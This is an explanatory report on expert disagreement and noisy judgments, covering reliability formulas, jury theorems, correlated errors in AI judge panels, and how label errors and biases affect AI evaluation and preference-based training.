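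### Teaching a system one expert's standards

If experts have stable standards, a developer could train an AI system to imitate each of them. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine experts who had scored business proposals based on patents. The researchers adapted Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to each expert using example scores in the prompt, further training, or "model editing", which makes targeted changes inside a model.

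The best method for each expert reproduced that expert's exact score between 23% and 46% of the time. The model did much better on technical validity than on innovativeness, which depends more on outside knowledge and personal values.

The experts' own explanations mostly didn't help. Adding an expert's stated criteria to their background when editing the model lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't put all of their judgment into words, and that criteria written after the scoring may be rationalisations. A stronger model might also make better use of the criteria. If people's explanations are an unreliable guide to their scores, the psychiatrists' interviews are weaker evidence too, because they took place after the scoring.

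The experts' standards may not have been stable either. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they compared, but the percentages would fit as few as eight.

### Average the verdicts or keep them apart?

Developers can treat disagreement between experts as error and average their scores, take a majority vote, or have them discuss disputed cases until they settle on an answer. The best argument for this is fairness to the people affected. A defendant's freedom shouldn't depend on which magistrate is on duty, even if every magistrate has thought carefully about bail. Averaging also reduces random error, and discussion can catch slips. And a chatbot has to send the user one reply, even when experts disagree about what it should be.

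Others treat disagreement as information. In 2015, the computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that it often comes from ambiguous material, vague instructions or real differences between people, and that a single "true" label hides these causes. Jafari and colleagues add that an average may represent nobody's view. If A gives a response 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3. On the scale they used, a 3 describes a response with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, but neither A nor C judged the response that way.

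One proposal is to ask experts to state their approach before they start, keep each expert's scores separate, and send the most contested cases to a person. Lin and colleagues propose that AI systems show several plausible judgments. But a record of every judgment also includes those that result from carelessness or ignorance, and we can't tell from three psychiatrists' scores how common each view is among psychiatrists.

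Experts often disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, even though the question has a right answer. In *CheXthought* (2026), a large collection of chest X-ray readings, agreement measured by kappa was 0.92 for a collapsed lung but only 0.30 for pneumonia. The pneumonia figure is about as low as the psychiatrists' best ICC, a different measure that also corrects for chance. Poor agreement therefore doesn't show that a question has no right answer.

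Much of the disagreement about pneumonia comes from differences in skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2019) that skill explains 39% of the variation in radiologists' diagnoses. It explains nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. An AI system shouldn't learn to treat a radiologist's frequent misses as a legitimate perspective. Keeping the separate readings is still useful, because they show the doctor that a case is uncertain and help a hospital find out who needs training.

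Chan and colleagues found that radiologists consider a missed case of pneumonia worse than a false alarm, so less skilled radiologists reasonably diagnose it more readily. If a hospital told all its radiologists to diagnose at the same rate, it would be treating a lack of skill as a difference in strictness. The researchers estimate that improving skill would work better than setting a uniform rate.

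In *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021), radiologists in India generally raised fewer false alarms than those in the United States but missed more cases. The researchers suggest that false alarms in India, where the disease is common, would send too many people for tests, while American doctors want to prevent any outbreak. Averaging the two groups' verdicts would produce a standard that suits neither country. A better approach would be to ask radiologists how likely tuberculosis is, average those estimates, and let each health service decide how high the probability must be before a patient gets a test.

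Researchers could partly answer C's question of whether a chatbot must remind a distressed user that it is an AI. They could measure whether reminders make people close the chat, as B might fear, or keep them from relying on the chatbot too much. But if reminders do both, no measurement can determine how many abandoned conversations are acceptable in exchange for less reliance. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores settles that tradeoff without anyone noticing. It is better to keep the positions separate until someone responsible for the chatbot chooses between them and explains why. A crisis line might reasonably choose differently from a general-purpose assistant.

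Developers therefore need to know which kind of disagreement they have before they merge the verdicts.

### How to tell the difference

The simplest test is to give the same judge the same item again. For breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), the results suggest most disagreement is random error. Pathologists who looked at the same material again six months later repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time, according to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. That is close to the 48% agreement between pathologists that Borgohain and Mariathas cite. The same pathologists repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer.

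Experts who judge the same case twice within a short time may remember their first answer. Some pathologists may have done so in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, where they repeated 91% to 96% of their verdicts about a tumour protein on the second day of testing. A retest also can't show whether experts disagree because one of them lacks knowledge or because they apply different standards. A judge who doesn't know about a drug's risks will make the same mistake again, and so will appear consistent.

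Letting judges see each other's reasons can help show whether someone is wrong when they disagree. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people, most of them graduate students in linguistics and computing, labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence made the other true, false or neither, and gave a reason for every label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense.

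They rejected about 11% of their own answers. In one case, a text said that a type of newspaper advert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the question was whether it could cost as much as $5. One person answered that the text ruled this out, but withdrew the answer after someone else pointed out that the text gives only the lowest price.

Removing the labels that people rejected from their own answers raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Removing those that most of the others rejected raised it to 0.69, although agreement is bound to rise when a group deletes the answers it dislikes. Even then, many pairs kept more than one label. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect personal habit, since *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that the same four people differed in how often they used each label. Hiding people's names is important because they may otherwise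 defer to a senior colleague without being persuaded.

Later outcomes, where they exist, are the best check on whether an expert was wrong. If radiologists differed only in how readily they diagnose pneumonia, those who diagnosed it more often would miss fewer cases. A radiologist who diagnoses it more often and also misses more cases must therefore be less skilled. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, derives a statistical test for whether a doctor, judge or manager makes systematic mistakes given the information available.

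Bail decisions are harder to check, because we can see whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases them. Earlier New York research cited by Manchanda and colleagues found that statistical models predicted missed court dates better than judges, so some of what looks like judicial philosophy may be poor prediction. For the psychiatrists, the outcome that matters is whether a person seeks help and gets better, which can take months or years. Imaginary users have no outcomes, so checking the psychiatrists' scores this way would require following real users.

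## How much does it help to add judges or choose better ones?

If experts disagree because each of them makes random errors, a developer can ask more experts and average their verdicts. For scores, the gain is easy to calculate. Suppose each judge's score is the item's quality plus an error of her own, and that quality accounts for a share $r$ of the variation in scores. Errors account for the other $1-r$. Averaging $k$ judges leaves the quality part unchanged but divides the variance of the errors by $k$, so the share due to quality becomes

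$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. The share $r$ is a single judge's reliability, which is the correlation we should expect between two judges' scores. It gives the reliability of the panel, which is the correlation we should expect between two separate panels of that size.

Beygelzimer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.575 between NeurIPS committees. Working backwards from that with $k$ = 3 reviewers gives a reliability of about 0.31 for one reviewer. The table shows how larger panels would do. Its last column assumes that opinions follow bell curves and that the conference accepts the 22.7% of papers with the highest average scores.

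| Reviewers per paper | Reliability | Accepted papers that another panel would reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 24% |

Even with 20 reviewers per paper, about a quarter of the accepted papers would be rejected if the conference ran its review again. Each of the roughly 8,000 reviewers would have to read about 23 papers instead of three or four.

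The calculation assumes that extra reviewers would be as good as the existing ones and that their errors are independent. It also counts any bias that reviewers share as reliability. If they all overrate papers on fashionable topics, for example, two panels will agree about those papers, and the reliability estimate will rise.

Reviewers at other conferences agree to different degrees. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.36 between two reviewers' scores at ICLR in 2023, but only 0.16 at CCN, a neuroscience conference where authors scored each other's short abstracts for impact. At those levels of agreement, the average of nine reviews of a CCN abstract is about as reliable as the average of three reviews of an ICLR paper.

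### Condorcet's theorem

The classic result on yes-or-no verdicts is the jury theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%. If each judge is right less than half the time, a larger panel does worse.

The second column of the table shows results for judges who each have a 70% chance of being right on every question. In the third column, judges are also right 70% of the time on average, but a fifth of the questions are misleading. Each judge has an 80% chance of being right on an ordinary question and a 30% chance on a misleading one.

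| Judges | Majority right, all questions alike | Majority right, one in five misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 21 | 97% | 80% |

In the third column, larger panels get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so accuracy stops rising at 80%. An AI-written report that confidently states a false result could mislead judges in the same way.

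Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence assumption. They prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds can still be wrong but do better than small groups.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

When errors correlate, we can calculate how many independent judges would give an equally precise average. If $n$ judges' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of $c$, the effective panel size is

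$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

With $c$ at 0.3, nine judges count as about 2.6 independent ones. A hundred count as about 3.3, which is already close to $1/c$, the limit for a panel of any size. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, described the limits as "remarkably low".

Adding judges doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Suppose all judges overrate long reports by one point, and each also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. A single judge's typical error on a long report is 2.2 points. Averaging four judges lowers it to 1.4, but averaging a hundred still leaves 1.02, almost all of it from the shared bias.

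### AI judges often make the same mistakes

Developers sometimes ask several AI models to vote, hoping that models from different companies will make different errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, false or neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said.

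The nine models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the same judges made independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of pairs, whereas independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

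The panel did no better than its best member. The best model scored 71.8% on this set of sentences, and it beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points on two other sets. A panel can still be useful, because a developer can't know which model is best without some trusted answers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and instructions counted as only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge.

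Adding copies of the same model helps much less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 within panels made of copies of one Qwen3 model. With the smallest of these models, increasing the number of votes from one to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. After correcting for correlation, the researchers could predict panels' accuracy to within about one percentage point, which is good evidence that shared errors explain the poor results.

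Better models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairwise judgments with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. The errors of five smaller models, each used with two sets of instructions, had an average correlation of 0.21. Mixing strong and weak models produced the most independent evidence, but on this test a majority vote of the three strong models was still more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%).

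Mistakes in the test's official answers could produce much of the 0.56 correlation. Suppose 5% of the official answers are wrong, and three judges each independently get 3% of questions wrong. Each judge will appear right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.59, because the same faulty answers count against all three. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the official answers barely changed the correlation. But they report this for the smaller models, which make so many real errors that a few faulty answers have little effect.

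The same doubt applies to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). It examined 83 cases in which a judging model called Jev was confident but disagreed with the official answer. The median verdict of three other AI models matched Jev's in 82 of them. Either all the models make the same mistakes or some of the official answers are wrong, and people would have to check those cases carefully to find out which.

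### Do people make more independent errors?

Kohli also estimated that ten people's labels for the same sentences are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice the figure for the AI panel. That implies people's errors have a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16.

This comparison favours people, because their majority defines the right answer. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counts as the right answer, and every AI model that reads it correctly is marked wrong. The people were also ordinary annotators rather than experts.

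When judgments are scored against answers supplied by someone else, people can share errors as much as AI models do. The online workers who marked reading answers for Henkel and Hills tended to get the same questions wrong. Their accuracy and agreement imply that their errors correlated at about 0.57, which would make ten workers equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten questions.

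There is much less evidence about shared errors among experts, because measuring them requires several experts per case and a right answer that doesn't come from experts' opinions. But experts in one field often learn from the same textbooks and teachers, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Discussing a case before giving a verdict can make their errors even less independent, as seems to have happened in the NIH's mock panels.

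### Giving better judges more weight

Organisers who can't afford more judges can give more weight to the accurate ones. Suppose two judges make independent errors, with a standard deviation of 1 point for one and 2 for the other. A plain average of their scores has an error variance of 1.25, compared with 1.0 for the better judge alone. The best method weights each judge by one divided by their error variance, so the better judge counts four times as much and the variance falls to 0.8.

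Judges' accuracy is hard to measure when nobody knows the items' true quality. In *Finding the Wise and the Wisdom in a Crowd*, Carayol and Jackson (2021) estimate the items' quality and each judge's bias and weight together. They treat each rating as the sum of the item's quality, the judge's general strictness or generosity, and an error whose size depends on the judge. With enough overlapping ratings, a computer can find the qualities, biases and weights that fit together best. In simulations, this made quality estimates up to a third more accurate than plain averages, and sometimes more.

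Carayol and Jackson applied the method to more than 45,000 expert ratings of Bordeaux wines. Wines with higher estimated quality sold for more, even after allowing for the ratings of the most famous critics. Experts who tasted a wine again later tended to move their ratings in the direction the estimate predicted. The method also gives a different ranking of the wines in the 1976 Judgment of Paris than the original averages did.

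Carayol and Jackson define accuracy as closeness to the average opinion of a very large crowd. Their method therefore gives less influence to an expert who notices a fault that everyone else misses, and more to critics who copy each other. It also assumes that judges' errors are independent. Kohli tried weighting AI judges by accuracy, among other methods, and the best stable one recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost through shared errors.

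Zahorodnii and colleagues tested a simpler version on the CCN reviews. They weighted reviewers by how close their past scores were to each paper's average score, then predicted the averages for other papers. The typical squared error fell by 16%, from 0.0554 to 0.0464. Some of that gain may come from favouring reviewers who score cautiously rather than those who judge better. The method also treats a strict reviewer as inaccurate, although organisers could correct for her strictness instead.

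Among 539 people, success as an author had almost no correlation (−0.02) with quality as a reviewer. Weighting reviews by the reviewer's success as an author gave no significant improvement.

### Can organisers pick out the good judges?

A competition could instead test its judges and keep only those who pass. Hodgson and Cao (2013), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, designed a test in which judges must give similar awards to identical wines, and calculated the odds of passing by luck. When they applied the test to a major competition, few judges passed, and many who failed had extensive experience in the wine industry.

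Accreditation helps only if the judges who pass keep judging well. Hodgson's earlier study found that judges' consistency in one year didn't predict their consistency in the next, but Mercier and Heiniger found that some gymnastics judges really are more accurate than others.

One likely reason is that Hodgson had only a dozen glasses per judge, while the gymnastics program has thousands of marks for some judges. Suppose wine judges' true scatter varies by about 15% between judges. With a dozen glasses each, results from two years would correlate at only about 0.26. Five times as many glasses would raise the correlation to 0.64, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

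The two tests also measure different things. Pouring the same wine again shows only how much a judge's scores vary from one glass to the next, and most tasters may be about equally inconsistent. The gymnastics program compares a judge with her colleagues, so it also detects stable habits, such as being too strict or overlooking a certain fault. Gymnastics judges also have a detailed rulebook, which some may learn better than others.

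Choosing better judges may not help much, even when the selection is accurate. With the 15% variation assumed above, a perfect test that kept the steadier half of judges would reduce random error about as much as adding a fourth judge to a panel of three. Choosing judges by reputation may not help at all, since the gymnastics federation's hand-picked reference judges were no more accurate than the others.

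### Should everyone review everything?

The philosophers Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) use Condorcet's theorem in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* to argue that science should replace review by journals with public review by anyone who wants to take part. A journal usually relies on one to three reviewers. If it rejects a paper, the next journal normally ignores the earlier reviews. Under public review every verdict would stay available, so each paper would have more of them even if researchers spent no more time reviewing. If the additional reviewers are as good as the journal's, even going from three reviews to five should improve the verdict.

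Arvan and colleagues give examples in which this kind of review seems to have worked. In 2007, a physicist without an academic post put a "theory of everything" online, and other physicists discussed it on blogs and in papers until they agreed that it was flawed. But ordinary papers may not attract volunteers the way famous claims do, and Arvan and colleagues accept that their evidence is anecdotal. *The Bystander Effect for Reviewers*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2024), reports that journals' appointed reviewers still improve papers in a field where researchers read everything online before publication.

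Arvan and colleagues concede that their argument for crowd review fails if journals choose clearly better reviewers. They doubt that journals do, because journal reviewers agree with each other so little that a crowd could hardly do worse. But a crowd could agree even less, and Li found that grant reviewers who worked close to an applicant's topic were better at recognising strong applications.

Judges' skill matters a lot. Three specialists who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 90% of the time. Matching them takes nine independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, or about 39 who are each right 60% of the time.

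A specialised field may not have enough experts for a large panel. Arvan and colleagues imagine subfields with 20 to 100 recognised experts. If a field has 30 experts who each write three papers a year, each expert would have to write 27 reviews a year for every paper to get nine expert reviews. Anyone who wanted a large panel to check an AI system's treatment plan for a rare cancer would face the same shortage. If journals' reviewers do turn out to be better, Arvan and colleagues suggest weighting reviewers by competence, which requires knowing each reviewer's competence. They also propose publishing the experts' average beside everyone's average, so that readers can see when the two differ.

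Larger crowds can also be worse for unusual work. *Crowd-sourced peer review* (Muller, 2025) models established researchers who favour work consistent with their own. In the model, the chance that they accept a revolutionary idea falls towards zero as the number of reviewers grows. Small panels are more likely to accept such an idea because random errors affect their decisions more. For example, if each reviewer has a 40% chance of supporting a revolutionary paper, a panel of three accepts it 35% of the time and a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time.

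### What a panel costs

GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) estimates the cost of one expert review at $86, for an average of 109 minutes' work. The estimate is probably too low, because it uses the median wage for each occupation and the graders were highly experienced. Doing the task from scratch took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361.

| Experts | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | $86 |
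| 3 | 5.5 | $258 |
| 9 | 16.4 | $774 |
| 20 | 36.3 | $1,720 |

Having four experts check the AI's work already takes more total time than doing the task without AI. If we treat the graders' chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.27 to 0.42 as the reliability of a single grader, a panel would need 13 to 25 experts to reach a reliability of 0.9. Their checking would take three to six times as much time as the task itself.

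A developer who only wants to know how often an AI system wins across hundreds of tasks needs far fewer graders per task, because random errors also average out across tasks. Large panels are mainly useful when a single verdict matters, such as whether a hospital can safely follow a particular treatment plan.

Organisers can save money by asking for a third opinion only when the first two experts disagree. The majority verdict is the same as if all three had judged every case, because a third expert cannot outvote two who agree. At GDPval's 71% agreement rate, and ignoring ties, this takes 2.3 experts on average and lowers the cost per case from $258 to about $197.

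## What does inconsistent judgment do to an AI system trained or graded on it?

GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but a developer who trains or tests an AI system on their verdicts needs to know how often they were right. We can estimate this if we assume that one piece of work in each pair really is better, that every expert picks it with the same probability $p$, and that experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

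$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

With $A$ at 0.71, $p$ is about 0.82, so each expert would be wrong about 18% of the time.

### Obvious pairs and coin flips

Experts would also agree 71% of the time if 42% of pairs were so obvious that every expert picked the better work, and everyone guessed on the other 58%. They would agree on all the obvious pairs and half of the others, which makes 42% + 29%, or 71%. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right in each case.

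| Experts | Majority right, all pairs equally hard | Majority right, 42% obvious and 58% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 71% |
| 3 | 92% | 71% |
| 9 | 99% | 71% |

Guessing which of two pieces of work is better does no harm if they are equally good. But if one contains a mistake that no expert can see, hiring more experts doesn't help.

GDPval used three graders for each piece of AI work, which is too few to tell these cases apart. When there are only two options, three graders either all agree or split two to one, so the agreement rate determines the share of unanimous verdicts. An agreement rate of 71% means that 56.5% of verdicts are unanimous in both cases. Nine graders, by contrast, would be unanimous on about 18% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on about 42% if the pairs were a mixture.

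The truth is probably somewhere in between. If experts misjudged 18% of pairs of every kind, an AI system whose work was always worse than the professional's would still win about 18% of its comparisons. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, so experts must make fewer mistakes on pairs where one piece of work is clearly better, and more on close ones.

Ties complicate the calculation because Patwardhan and colleagues give them half credit. If graders called ties at random a fifth of the time, the same 71% would mean they were right about 89% of the time when they picked a winner.

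Shared mistakes, by contrast, make the formula overestimate accuracy. The online workers who marked answers to reading questions for Henkel and Hills made many of the same mistakes, so the formula would put their accuracy at 91%, when it was actually 73%.

### Agreement between people is not the limit for a machine

OpenAI's automated grader matched human experts 66% of the time, and it is tempting to treat the experts' own 71% as the best that any machine could do. But if all pairs are equally hard, a perfect grader would match an expert whenever the expert was right, which is 82% of the time. A grader with accuracy $q$ matches an expert with probability

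$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. A match rate of 66% then means that the automated grader is right about 75% of the time.

The 82% is a reliability ceiling. Even a grader that never made a mistake couldn't match individual experts more often than that, because the experts' own errors cause the remaining disagreements. If some pairs are obvious and experts can only guess on the rest, the ceiling is only 71%, because no grader can predict a guess more than half the time. These cases are the extremes, so if the experts are interchangeable and judge independently, the ceiling for any mixture of easy and hard pairs lies between 71% and 82%. The lower bound is the rate at which the experts agree with each other.

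The automated grader's 66% also looks worse if some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips. The grader would match experts on half of the coin flips, as anyone would, so it would have to be wrong about 12% of the obvious pairs to end up at 66%. An AI judge that misses what any expert would notice is more dangerous than one that is slightly less reliable everywhere, and the match rate alone isn't enough to tell which kind this grader is.

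If a single judge's scores have reliability $r$, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with them at only $\sqrt{r}$. A NeurIPS reviewer's reliability is about 0.31, which puts the ceiling at 0.56. Averaging three reviewers' scores raises the reliability to 0.58 and the ceiling to 0.76, so a developer who wants to show that an AI reviewer is very good needs several human reviewers for each paper.

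### What wrong verdicts do to a test

Random errors pull a test result towards 50%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the general formula, which they use to estimate how often an AI system fails:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the true rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge reports, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-failures that the judge reports as failures. The formula also works for wins. If a system's work is better in 60% of comparisons and judges are wrong 18% of the time, whether the system's work is better or worse, the system will appear to win 56.4% of comparisons (0.18 + 0.64 × 0.6).

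The lead over 50% has shrunk from 10 points to 6.4, and smaller differences take more comparisons to detect. The number needed rises by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the share of wrong verdicts. If all pairs are equally hard, this factor equals $1/(2A-1)$, where $A$ is the agreement rate, so we can calculate it without knowing $e$.

| Two judges agree | Each is right | A true 60% appears as | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect judges |
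|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 53% | 10 times |
| 63% | 75% | 55% | 3.8 times |
| 71% | 82% | 56% | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 89% | 58% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 95% | 59% | 1.25 times |

If one system beats another 60% of the time, a developer with perfect judges would need about 190 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With judges who agree with each other 71% of the time, the developer would need about 480, which would cost about $41,000 at GDPval's estimate of $86 per expert review. If the better system wins only 52% of the time, which is more realistic for two strong rivals, the developer would need about 12,000 comparisons from the same judges, costing about $1 million.

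Errors that consistently favour one side are worse than random ones, because collecting more comparisons doesn't remove them. Suppose judges always recognise when the AI's work is better, but its formatting misleads them in 18% of the cases where it is worse. An AI whose work is better in 60% of comparisons will then appear to win 67% of them.

Rare failures are especially hard to measure. If an AI system gives dangerous advice 1% of the time, and a judge catches 82% of these cases but also wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, the judge will flag 5.8% of all answers. If the system gave dangerous advice twice as often, the judge would flag 6.5%. Someone who looked only at the flag rate would hardly notice the difference.

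If we know the error rates, we can invert the formula to recover the true rate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues refine this for developers who have many labels from an AI judge and a few from people. Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using the human labels to keep the error rates within a plausible range. Its best version reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

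But the method treats the human labels as the truth. Suppose the AI judge is perfect, the true rate is 60%, and the people are wrong 18% of the time. Each human mistake will look like a mistake by the AI judge, and the correction will change the judge's accurate 60% to 56.4%.

### Why a model can learn past random errors

Training can be more forgiving than testing. Suppose people would choose answer A over answer B with probability $\pi$, and a random share $e$ of their recorded choices are then reversed by accident. The share of choices for A becomes

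$$e + (1-2e)\,\pi$$

If 30% of choices are reversed, a 95% preference shrinks to 68% and a 60% preference shrinks to 54%. Both stay above 50%, as they would at any error rate under one half. A reward model fitted to these choices will therefore predict weaker preferences, but with enough data it will still rank the answers in the right order.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this on four public collections of pairwise choices. They reversed 30% of the choices at random and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Their confidence drifted towards 50%, as the formula predicts, and matched their real accuracy more closely. On one collection, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

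The accuracy figures are less reassuring than they look, because a coin flip also keeps part of the peak. If a reward model is right on 70% of pairs at its best, guessing would keep 71% of that. The worst result, 79%, would then mean an accuracy of about 55%, with most of the advantage over guessing gone. It came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers in 2022. (A chat version of the same model kept 93%, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.)

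HH-RLHF probably had noisy labels before anyone reversed any. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the dataset's 321,600 labels are noisy. That seems too high if "noisy" means wrong. If 39% of the crowdworkers' choices were wrong, researchers who never made a mistake would have agreed with them only 61% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, who surely made some mistakes, agreed with them about 63% of the time. Perhaps the estimate includes many pairs of responses with no clear winner.

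A developer can compensate for random errors with more labels, but the number needed rises quickly with the error rate. For close pairs, the factor is the same as in testing, so a developer needs about 2.4 times as many labels if 18% are wrong and about six times as many if 30% are wrong. But in the 2024 tests, enlarging a collection didn't always improve results on a broader benchmark, and sometimes made them worse. On some tasks, 10,000 examples from a relevant collection gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

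### Students that outperform their teachers

If a model can learn past its teachers' errors, people might be able to train systems that are more capable than they are. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation, by letting a weak AI model stand in for the people. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

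$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

For example, the teacher might be right 60% of the time, and a student trained on its labels 80% of the time. If the same student would have reached 90% with correct labels, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap between 60% and 90%.

When GPT-4 learned language tasks from the labels of a GPT-2-level model, it recovered close to 80% of the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. This required a change to the training that let GPT-4 keep its confident answers when they contradicted the weak labels. But when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, ordinary training on the weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap. Reward models perform this same task, so the result suggests that training them on inconsistent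 human choices may also work poorly. The experiment also can't show how a strong model would respond to human mistakes, which might be easier to imitate than a small model's.

Later work uses models to override human judgments directly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that training on the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that reversing the human labels on those pairs made it better. Label smoothing, a gentler option, also helped. It trains the model to treat each recorded choice as probable rather than certain, so a single wrong label has less influence.

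*RLTHF* (2025) reversed every human choice that a model disputed, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a collection of summaries. Language models trained on the edited labels improved more than those trained on the originals. The paper concludes that the model corrected more errors than it introduced. That is plausible where hurried crowdworkers made mistakes, but the procedure would also erase a minority view that the model failed to understand.

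### When the errors have a pattern

Random reversals are the easiest kind of error to learn past, and real judges don't make mistakes at random. Suppose they prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time when it is also the longer one, but only 40% of the time when it is shorter. If both situations are equally common, judges are wrong 35% of the time overall. With 35% random errors and enough data, a reward model could rank every pair correctly. With this pattern, it learns to prefer the longer answer every time, so it is right on only half of the pairs and is less accurate than the judges who taught it. (The Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices exactly if being longer is worth 1.3 points of reward and being better is worth only 0.9.)

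*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes tests with errors of this sort, in which the chance of a reversed label depended on features of the pair, including length. As the share of reversed labels grew, every standard method in the comparison became much less accurate, and the trained models wrote worse text. A new method that estimates how likely each label is to be reversed still performed well. Shen, Sharma and Qin used different training methods, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the error pattern, but their results differ in the way the arithmetic implies.

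Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that dropping raters who disagree with the majority doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. They also note that raters can share a bias without influencing each other. If long shifts make most people slightly more impatient, the average judgment will move even if each person judges independently.

Whether raters have a preference at all matters too. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a reward model can reasonably learn. But the usual training procedure treats her choices the same way as those of raters who have no preference, or who respond to something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of the answers.

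### How training magnifies a lean

Even a slight lean in the reward model can dominate the finished system. If the last stage of training from human feedback runs to completion, the probability of each output $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start, and suppose that judges chose the first one 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a reward gap of about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common choice, the trained model favours the first answer by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. It gives that answer 98% of the time.

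This is why random error and bias have such different effects. If the first answer is better and judges chose it only 60% of the time because they were careless, training corrects their errors. If it is worse and they chose it because it was longer, training turns a mild preference for longer answers into a nearly absolute one. Real training usually stops before this point, but it moves in the same direction.

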